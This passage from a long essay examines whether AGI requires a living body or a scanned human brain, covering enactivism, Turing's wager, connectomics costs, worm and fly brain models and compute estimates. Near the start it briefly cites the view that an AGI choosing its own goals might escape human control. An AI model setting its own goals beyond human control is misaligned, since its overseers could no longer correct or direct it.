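According to Jaeger and colleagues, nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't want anything. But in the tea example, the same features of the cup matter whether the robot or its owner wants tea. Deep Blue had no needs, yet it could tell good moves from bad ones because its engineers had given it a goal. Perhaps things can go well or badly for a system only if it maintains itself, but the argument doesn't show that a system must maintain itself to be competent.

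Some researchers want a machine without goals of its own. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines general intelligence as "work on command". Roli and colleagues themselves say that an AGI that chose its own goals might be beyond human control, which would defeat the purpose of building a beneficial machine.

A machine can still misinterpret goals that people give it, because instructions are often vague. A machine told to make a shop run better has to decide what "better" means, and it may misjudge this because it doesn't share the owner's needs. Dreyfus's point about human needs is plausible here. But human employees also misjudge what an owner means, and researchers can test how often machines do.

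Roli and colleagues concede that a sophisticated algorithm might be indistinguishable in practice from a true agent, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They reply that their theory explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the theory, but it doesn't show that machines must fail at any particular task.

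*Sense-Making Reconsidered* challenges the argument from within a related tradition, enactive theory, which ties the mind to the activity of living bodies. According to the paper, enactive theories long held that the linguistic competence of today's models was impossible without a living being's perspective. It argues that language models have now overcome the problem of common sense in practice, so either they make sense of the world without being alive, or this competence doesn't require sense-making. The paper prefers the first option, but accepting either means giving up the claim that such competence requires a living organism.

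Whether consciousness or understanding needs biology is a separate question from whether intelligence does, because a machine that felt and understood nothing could still be an AGI under the usual definition if it could do the work. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, so well that people outside think he is fluent. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, which he thought depends on causal powers of the brain. But he assumed that the answers would be good, so his example doesn't show a limit on what machines can do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, because he links it to how the brain regulates the body, but he also thinks a system could be intelligent without being conscious. In *Against AI Understanding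 and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs reject claims that language models understand or feel. By contrast, Dennett (1994) says in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* that robots might become conscious, because people are "a sort of robot" and are already conscious.

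## Whether sharper brain imaging would yield a model of intelligence

Someone who thinks brains have something machines lack could try to copy a brain part by part, without first understanding how it works. One claim about this approach is that engineers will be able to copy a human brain into a computer once imaging is fine enough. A separate claim is that AGI has to wait until they can. The first could be true and the second false, because engineers might build an AGI another way before then.

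The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the neuroscientist Henry Markram are the best-known supporters of the first claim. In 2009 Markram told a conference that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. Today's supporters allow more time. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons says he once found the idea absurd but now thinks his readers may well live to see a human brain running on a computer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says this will happen eventually and expects it to take a few decades. These two endorsements aren't independent, because Schons was on the team that wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the whole field, and one member of that team works at the Allen Institute (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

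Current advocates of the second claim are harder to find. Kurzweil came close in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he expected brain scans to supply much of the software for human-level AI, but he didn't argue that they were the only possible source. Landgrebe and Smith say that emulation is the only way, but they think it is impossible. Some people who write about emulation now expect AGI to come first. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that AGI would remove one of the main bottlenecks in mapping brains.

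### Turing's program

The best-known warning about modelling a brain from the outside is now called Turing's wager. Turing (1950) had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from these replies what it would return for a number they hadn't tried, even if they had a thousand years.

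There are 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that start with zeros. At two seconds each, trying them all would take 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or more than 600 million years. In a thousand years an investigator could try about 16 billion of them, fewer than two in every million.

The investigator could instead look for the program itself. If each unit of storage held a 0 or a 1, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Yet if the wrong programs reply more or less at random, 20 replies would almost certainly eliminate them all, because each wrong program has about one chance in 10¹⁶ of matching a given reply. The replies contain enough information to identify the program, but, as with a good cipher, nobody has a fast way to use it.

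Human behaviour is probably easier to predict than this program was, since language models have learned a lot about how people write. But predicting what someone writes is different from recovering the steps in their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention.

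Turing was answering critics who said that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. He agreed that nobody could write such rules, but he distinguished them from the laws of nature that govern what a person's body does. The Manchester program followed exact laws that nobody could have discovered by watching it, so failing to find such laws for people doesn't show that there are none.

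### Measuring inside the box

Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) apply the example to the brain in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*. They point out that modern researchers have two advantages over Turing's investigator. Researchers can take measurements inside the brain, much as an engineer could measure electrical charges inside the Manchester computer while it ran, and each measurement rules out some candidate equations. They also have supercomputers that can test thousands of predictions a second.

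Thwaites and colleagues don't think sharper imaging is nearly enough. Someone also has to come up with candidate equations, and few people have done so for processes like understanding language. Three of the most requested search terms in the *Kymata Atlas*, a Cambridge database of equations for brain processes, were "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", and nobody has an equation for any of them. Even for the Manchester program, the candidate equations might outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, and any part of the brain would have more. Thwaites and colleagues therefore reject the prediction, which they attribute to Kurzweil and Markram, that we will have a complete catalogue of the brain's equations within about fifty years. They call the task time-consuming but not impossible, and recommend modelling the processes that matter for particular illnesses or technologies.

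The number of candidates matters less if the measurements are good enough. The Manchester computer stored its programs as spots of charge on the screens of cathode-ray tubes. Someone who could read every spot and knew what the circuits did with them could copy Turing's program without guessing any equations. People who want to emulate a brain from a scan hope to do the same. They need instruments to record everything that matters in a brain, and knowledge of what neurons do with it.

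### What each imaging method can show

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To trace connections reliably, researchers usually want each point in a three-dimensional image to be 10 to 20 nanometres across.

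Functional MRI, the usual way to observe a healthy person's brain at work, falls far short of this. It detects changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall over about ten seconds after neurons become active. Each one-millimetre point in an image covers tens of thousands of neurons, and more than 20 spoken words can affect a single image.

Optical recording can follow individual neurons. Researchers genetically alter an animal's neurons to glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire, and watch through a window in the skull. Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Researchers embed a piece of dead brain in a gel that swells in water, which pulls the parts of its cells apart. Electron microscopy uses a beam of electrons and doesn't require enlarging the tissue, but researchers usually have to cut it into thousands of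 very thin slices.

| Method | Finest detail | Volume covered | Speed | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | About half a millimetre | Whole human brain | One useful reading about every 10 seconds | Living |
| Optical recording | About 0.5 to 1 micrometre | Up to a million neurons near the surface of a mouse's brain | About two readings a second at that scale | Living, after surgery |
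| Expansion microscopy | About 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth | A thousandth of a cubic millimetre | 6.5 hours for that volume | Dead |
| Electron microscopy | 10 nanometres or finer | About one cubic millimetre | About two months for that volume on one of the fastest machines | Dead |

These figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the time of two months. That follows from their estimate that a 91-beam microscope can record up to 200 million points a second in continuous use.

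None of these methods shows both the wiring and the activity of a whole human brain. Light scatters in living tissue, so even the best optical systems can image little more than a millimetre deep. Electrodes can reach deeper, but each one records only the cells around it, and inserting enough of them to cover a brain would destroy it. During brain surgery, researchers have recorded up to about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible, in which case better imaging will mostly provide more detailed images of dead brains.

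X-rays from particle accelerators can image large volumes quickly. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain this way and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a brain would take a little over two years. Each point in the image will be 300 nanometres across, six times the width of the thinnest axons, so the map will show cells and the long routes between regions but not individual synapses.

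### One cubic millimetre of cortex

In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the brain's outer layer. Surgeons had removed the tissue while treating a patient for epilepsy. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) reports that the researchers cut the tissue into more than 5,000 slices, which contained 57,000 cells, 150 million synapses and 230 millimetres of blood vessels. About 16,000 of the cells were neurons, and when the map came out, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

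The images took up more than 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. The sample's exact volume was about 1.05 cubic millimetres, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Scaling up gives

1.4 petabytes × (1,200,000 / 1.05) = 1.6 million petabytes,

or 1.6 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by assuming two bytes for every point and points 10 nanometres across. The lower figure would fill about 53 million hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

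Storage probably won't be the main obstacle, though. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images to as little as 1/128 of their original size and could still trace the neurons. That much compression would reduce the number of drives needed to about 420,000. Recording a whole brain in a year without compression would produce about 600 terabits of data a second. Google has reported more than 20 times that network capacity inside its data centres.

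A map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is less ambitious than a human brain map, but it lets researchers compare what a neuron did with what it was connected to. The MICrONS consortium, a group of laboratories, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions over six days. It then mapped the same piece of brain with electron microscopes and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers can't make the same comparison for the human sample, because nobody had recorded its neurons one by one before the operation.

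### Costs and speeds by 2026

Imaging a brain takes much less work than correcting the tracing of its neurons. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then look for places where it has joined two neurons or cut one in half. On the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. According to the forum post on the AI transition, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate, or about 150 million years of full-time work for one person.

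*Scaling connectomics*, a report from the British research charity Wellcome, is the source of the usual estimates for mapping a mouse brain. According to Schons's summary of its 2023 figures, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio (2024) uses the same estimates to argue that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost. E11 Bio is developing a way to reduce proofreading, so it has a reason to emphasise this share, but the figures support its claim.

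Schons now thinks that someone could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, on E11 Bio's technique of giving neurons different combinations of proteins that act as barcodes, and on PATHFINDER, a Google tool that speeds up proofreading to about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, proofreading a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would still take about 6.7 million hours, which at $15 an hour would use up the entire $100 million. His estimate therefore depends on the barcodes eliminating most of the remaining proofreading, but E11 Bio has so far demonstrated them only on a piece of mouse brain of about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

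Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, projects a cost of about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring the human total below $100 billion. This is an extrapolation from small animals, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

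Scanning is also getting faster, at least on ordinary equipment. In January 2026, the Harvard Gazette reported on SmartEM, which uses machine learning to direct an electron microscope to important details and reduce the time spent on the rest. Its developers say this makes scanning seven times faster. SmartEM speeds up common single-beam microscopes, so it will mainly let more laboratories take part. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes another project to spread the technology, led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for a map of the fruit fly's brain.

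Mapping even a small brain takes years, however. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the latest fly map, with about 150,000 neurons, took about four years. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain in this detail. At the speeds Zanichelli and colleagues describe, scanning a human brain within a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes working at once. That would be an enormous industrial project, but it is physically possible.

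### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even if sharper imaging produced a complete connectome, a map of every neuron and every connection, it wouldn't show how strongly each neuron affects the others, and this can change what a circuit does. Suppose a simple neuron fires if its total input is more than 1, and two other neurons connect to it. If each connection has a strength of 0.6, the neuron fires only when both of the others do. If each has a strength of 1.2, either one is enough. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, but the first circuit computes "and" and the second computes "or". Similarly, someone who knew how the units of a language model were connected, but not its weights, couldn't make it produce a sensible sentence.

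Electron microscope images contain some clues to a synapse's strength, since larger synapses tend to be stronger, but they reveal little about the brain's chemistry. A synapse's effect depends on which chemical the first neuron releases and which receptors the second one has, and a neuron's readiness to fire depends on the channels in its membrane. Neurons also release hundreds of kinds of small proteins called neuropeptides, which can spread beyond a single synapse and act for much longer than ordinary signals. In fruit flies, they influence feeding, aggression and sleep. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody knows how much neuropeptides contribute to the brain's processing of information.

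Expansion microscopy can supply part of this chemical detail. Researchers can label particular proteins in the expanded tissue, and have shown more than 20 in the same piece of mouse brain. They have also trained software to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. These results are good reason to expect more chemical detail in later maps, although 20 proteins are a small fraction of those in a synapse.

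A scan of a dead brain also records only a single moment. Synapses can change within minutes, and over days or weeks neurons grow new branches and lose old ones. An emulation that couldn't change like this might remember the person's past but couldn't learn anything lasting. To make it learn, its builders would need to know the rules by which connections change, which a single scan doesn't reveal.

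Zanichelli and colleagues propose to work out these rules, and how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour, in small animals where researchers can measure both. They would then use the results to interpret maps of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it works only if human neurons follow rules that researchers can discover in worms, fish, flies and mice.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

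In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what neuroscientists could learn from nearly perfect data. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed its layers under a microscope, worked out how all its transistors were connected and built a simulation. Jonas and Kording ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated them as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of any brain.

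One of their experiments copied a standard method in neuroscience, damaging part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled each of 3,510 transistors in turn. All three games still started in 1,565 cases, and none did in 1,560. Disabling any of the other 385 transistors stopped only one or two of the games. Each transistor does a small, general job, such as helping to add two numbers, and the games rely on these jobs differently. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the results that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors", specific to that game.

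Jonas and Kording also tried other methods, including looking for transistors whose activity matched the brightness of the screen and averaging activity over whole areas of the chip, as functional MRI does with a brain. They found plenty of patterns, but none that would have explained how the chip worked. If these methods fail on a simple device that engineers already understand, more data of the same kind probably won't be enough to explain a brain. Brains differ from chips in many ways, so some of the methods may work better on them, but researchers have no designer's manual for the brain to check the results against.

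The experiment also gives some support to people who want to copy brains, because a simulation built from pictures of the chip ran the games correctly. The simulation's builders didn't need to understand Donkey Kong or know how the chip as a whole processed information. They did need to know what a transistor does, and transistors of the same type all do nearly the same thing. Neurons vary far more, so anyone copying a brain would have to find the right settings for each one.

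### Different settings with the same behaviour

Adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings from a real brain may not reveal those settings, because many different settings can give the same activity. Neuroscientists call this parameter degeneracy.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 with a model of a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. The circuit produces a steady rhythm in which three kinds of neuron fire in turn. They ran the model with more than 20 million combinations of neuron properties and connection strengths, and compared the results with recordings from real animals. About 450,000 combinations, or 2.2%, produced a realistic rhythm. Some of these combinations were very different but produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

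For example, suppose that a circuit's output is the product of two settings, *a* and *b*, and that recordings show an output of 6. Settings of 2 and 3 fit the recordings perfectly, but so do 1 and 6. Now suppose that a drug raises *a* by 1. The output rises to 3 × 3 = 9 if the settings were 2 and 3, but to 2 × 6 = 12 if they were 1 and 6. Someone who had chosen the wrong pair would have a model that matched all the earlier recordings but failed to predict the drug's effect.

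The example also suggests a remedy, which is to disturb the circuit and see how it responds. Researchers can do this in animals by using light to switch on genetically altered neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such experiments to be essential for accurate emulations, because passive recordings often can't identify the settings, even with the full wiring diagram. But nobody can do these experiments neuron by neuron in a living person.

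Degeneracy is a serious obstacle to copying a particular person, because the copy needs settings close to that person's own. Producing another system of the same type is easier, as with Simon's hurricanes. Any of the 450,000 combinations produces a working rhythm, and many combinations may likewise produce intelligence, although engineers would still have to find one.

### Turing's alternative

Turing proposed to reach machine intelligence through programming, and didn't suggest that engineers wait for a better view of the brain. He guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits could converse well enough to pass for human. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating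 it.

The experimenter would build one such machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. He had already taught one of these machines a few things with rewards and punishments, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

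He also hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He was probably too optimistic, because evolution has shaped children's brains in detail. But engineers now train language models in a broadly similar way. GPT-6 Astra did well at unfamiliar games and proved open conjectures when the largest detailed map of human brain tissue covered less than a millionth of a brain. Anyone who still thinks that AGI must wait for sharper imaging needs to explain which abilities machines can't acquire through this kind of training, and what engineers could learn from a scan that would let them build those abilities.

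## What models built from brain data have shown

Researchers can already test how well copying a brain works without a scan of a human one. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of one animal's nervous system since 1986 and a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain since 2024, and modellers have built programs from both.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and is usually said to have 302 neurons. John White and colleagues took 15 years to map them, largely by tracing neurons across printed microscope images with coloured pens. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 1986 map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. White's team combined images from five animals, which may matter because later maps suggest that as many as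 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

A home computer can easily simulate the worm's 302 neurons, but no simulation yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, built models of the neurons, muscles and body. In the version its developers described in 2018, the neurons moved the body, but nothing the body sensed affected the neurons. The simulated worm could crawl, but real worms also follow scents, seek out their preferred temperature and learn to avoid smells associated with harm. The modellers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, so they borrowed some values from other species.

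BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds information about its surroundings back to its neurons. It has 136 neurons, each divided into pieces less than two micrometres long, with 14 kinds of ion channel. Zhao and colleagues checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and gave the rest similar values according to their function. They then adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in living worms. The model drives a body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards a chemical source in simulated fluid. When the researchers removed the synapses or the gap junctions, the worm moved forward less well. This is progress, but the model has fewer than half of a real worm's neurons and shows only one kind of behaviour. The match with living worms' activity is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because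 the researchers tuned the model to produce it.

Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modeling the worms' biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or about 14 seconds. They estimated that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

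Signals in the worm don't always follow the wiring. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in worms' heads while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what the wiring diagram predicts, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm includes them.

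The lack of a lifelike model of the worm after four decades is weak evidence that nervous systems can't be modelled. For about half of that time nobody could switch a worm's neurons on with light, and large-scale recording came later still. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from those measurements also failed, the case that nervous systems can't be modelled would be much stronger.

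### A fly's brain in a computer

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and its wiring explained more than one might expect from the worm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 of these neurons, with over 50 million connections, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

They used a very simple model of a neuron, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires when the total passes a threshold. For example:

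new total = 0.95 × old total + input

Suppose the threshold is 7 and each step lasts a millisecond. With an input of 3 per step, the total goes from 3 to 5.85 to 8.56, so the neuron fires on the third step and the total resets to zero. With an input of 0.3 per step, the total rises towards 6 but never passes it, so the neuron never fires.

In Shiu and colleagues' model, one neuron's effect on another depends on how many synapses connect them and on whether the first neuron probably excites or inhibits the second. A single number sets the strength of every synapse in the model. The researchers chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a certain motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. That neuron helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

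The researchers then used the model to predict the results of experiments on feeding and on cleaning the antennae. They tested these predictions by silencing or switching on particular neurons in real flies and recording the activity of others. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also led them to find that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

The model assumes that neurons are silent until something stimulates them, that gap junctions don't exist, and that chemicals such as dopamine only excite neurons. Its success despite these assumptions suggests that counting synapses is a good enough substitute for measuring their strength, at least in these circuits. But both circuits are well-studied pathways from a sensation to a fairly simple movement, and the model may do much worse on behaviour that depends on memory or on the fly's internal state.

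Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found another way to fill in what the wiring doesn't show. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and kept the connections from the map. Then they trained the unknown settings, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, until the network could estimate movement in clips from an animated film. Although they didn't train it on recordings from flies, its neurons responded much as the real ones do, and some responded most strongly to edges moving in a particular direction. The result depended heavily on having the right wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

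### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation has over 125,000 neurons and that the body runs in a physics simulator. Futurism quotes a co-founder's claim that the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove several behaviours. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company was more cautious and called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, objected that the claim that Eon had "uploaded" a fly spread on social media before anyone could examine it. The group wants researchers to agree on what would count as success.

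The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment, published two weeks later, in which researchers got a network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can hardly contain instructions for walking. If deep learning can supply what the wiring lacks, a virtual fly that walks well is poor evidence that the fly's own wiring produces the walking. A fairer test would replace the fly's connectome with a scrambled one or a worm's, train everything else in the same way, and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

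A virtual fly can move realistically without a connectome. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues simulated a fly body with 67 segments and trained an ordinary artificial neural network, rather than an emulation of a fly's brain, to control it. The network learned to make the body walk, fly and make sharp turns like those of real flies.

Models of the brain alone also leave out part of the fly's control system, the ventral nerve cord. It is roughly the fly's spinal cord and has about 33,000 neurons in males. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how the nervous system connects to the rest of the body. The map suggests that many local circuits coordinate behaviour without one central controller.

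### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

In 2009, Markram promised to build a human brain within ten years, based on his experience with a much smaller target at the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which he had led since 2005. In 2013 he helped launch the European Union's Human Brain Project. He measured types of neuron and the rules by which they tend to connect, then had a computer generate a circuit that follows those rules. Such a circuit is typical of a species but does not copy any individual animal's brain.

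In 2015 Markram's team published the most detailed simulation of brain tissue yet made, covering about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. It produced waves of activity like those in living brains. Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, objects that much simpler models also produce such waves, so they don't show that the detail was right. The measurements used to build the simulation came mostly from slices of rodent brain kept at room temperature, and the simulated tissue had no behaviour to compare with an animal's. Frégnac also cites a review by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who concluded that much of the detail probably did not affect some of the simulation's main predictions.

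According to Frégnac, the goals of Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project shifted from simulating a whole human brain to building databases, brain atlases and computing tools. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the Human Brain Project in 2014, and Markram lost control of it soon afterwards. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, and Blue Brain ended the following year. Frégnac puts their combined funding at more than €1 billion. The projects produced useful atlases and software but did not simulate a human brain.

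This forecast failed, and its failure shows the risk of adding detail that nobody can check. It is weaker evidence about whether a computer could ever run a human brain, because the projects never had the data needed to simulate one.

### How much detail one neuron needs

Shiu and colleagues treated each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, long branches where nearby inputs can interact before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this adds by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron. (They published the final version in 2021.)

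A network with a single hidden unit (one unit between the input and the output) predicted the pulses of an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses almost perfectly, to the millisecond. The next target was a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. A search through ordinary networks found none that fitted it well, but a network with seven layers of 128 units did.

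The seven-layer network has 896 units. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre where Beniaguev's team worked, says that matching one cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 artificial ones. The number depends on how close the match must be. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four layers did nearly as well as seven.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let much more current through when the membrane around them is already excited. Several inputs close together on a branch can therefore have a far larger effect than the same inputs spread out. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from their simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate it.

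Segev's group has since compared human and rat neurons. News reports in July 2026 followed Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a press release about a paper in *PNAS* called *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. In the preprint, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained the same three-layer network on detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. The worse the network did on a neuron, the more complex they rated that neuron:

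complexity = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − *AUC*)) / 2

Here *AUC* is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. These averages correspond to *AUC* values of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network wrongly ranks about six pairs in a thousand for a neuron with the human average and three for one with the rat average. The difference is statistically clear, but a small network imitates both kinds of neuron quite well by this measure.

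Human neurons scored higher mainly because their dendrites have more surface area and their NMDA receptors are more numerous and respond more sharply. The study used random inputs, so it shows what these neurons could compute but not what they actually compute in a living brain.

Aizenbud and colleagues fixed their network at three layers in advance, as a yardstick, so their work doesn't show that reproducing one neuron requires three layers. Pogled.info, a Bulgarian site, wrote that it does, and concluded that the computing needed for 86 billion neurons would grow "exponentially" beyond what hardware and power supplies allow. But the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and it would limit AGI only if a machine had to imitate neurons.

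### Levels of detail and computing power

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on the level of detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed levels at which someone might emulate a brain and, for most of them, estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time. Each level includes the detail of the ones above it in the table.

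| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Population network | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's pulses and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Amounts of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Amounts of each protein and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ |
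| Protein complexes | How proteins join together | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | Where these complexes are inside the cell | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

The spiking figure can be reconstructed from about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. Updating these 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second takes 10¹⁸ operations a second. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking and metabolome. The metabolome level takes ten million times as much computation as the spiking level, so disagreement about biology matters far more here than any likely improvement in chips.

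Beniaguev and colleagues' network can also be used to estimate how much computation simulating a brain would take. It has 9.2 million adjustable numbers. Using each in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, so 86 billion such networks, one for each neuron in the brain, would need about 1.6 × 10²¹. This estimate is probably far too high, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

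In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, whether or not it copied the brain's inner workings. One of his methods starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 pulse a second on average. If handling a pulse takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

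A single top AI chip can now do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. If Carlsmith is right, current hardware is already fast enough for machines to match human abilities. But he stressed that the right software might be very hard to create, and his estimate doesn't cover how to find it.

The main hardware problem in copying a brain is now memory rather than raw speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse's brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one chip can manage. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and a leading chip holds 288 gigabytes. At the same 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. Human neurons have more synapses, so the true figure is probably higher, and the chips would also have to exchange signals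 quickly. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but they used simplified neurons and had no map of any real person's connections, so we can match the brain's number of neurons and still learn little about a human mind.

### Models that learn from brain activity

Other researchers have given up on building a brain from its parts and instead train networks to predict its activity, much as companies train language models to predict text. The Transmitter describes a model that Eric Wang and colleagues in the MICrONS consortium published in *Nature* in April 2025. They used recordings from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Weiler explains in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that the mice were watching action films. The model takes in a film and predicts how each neuron will respond.

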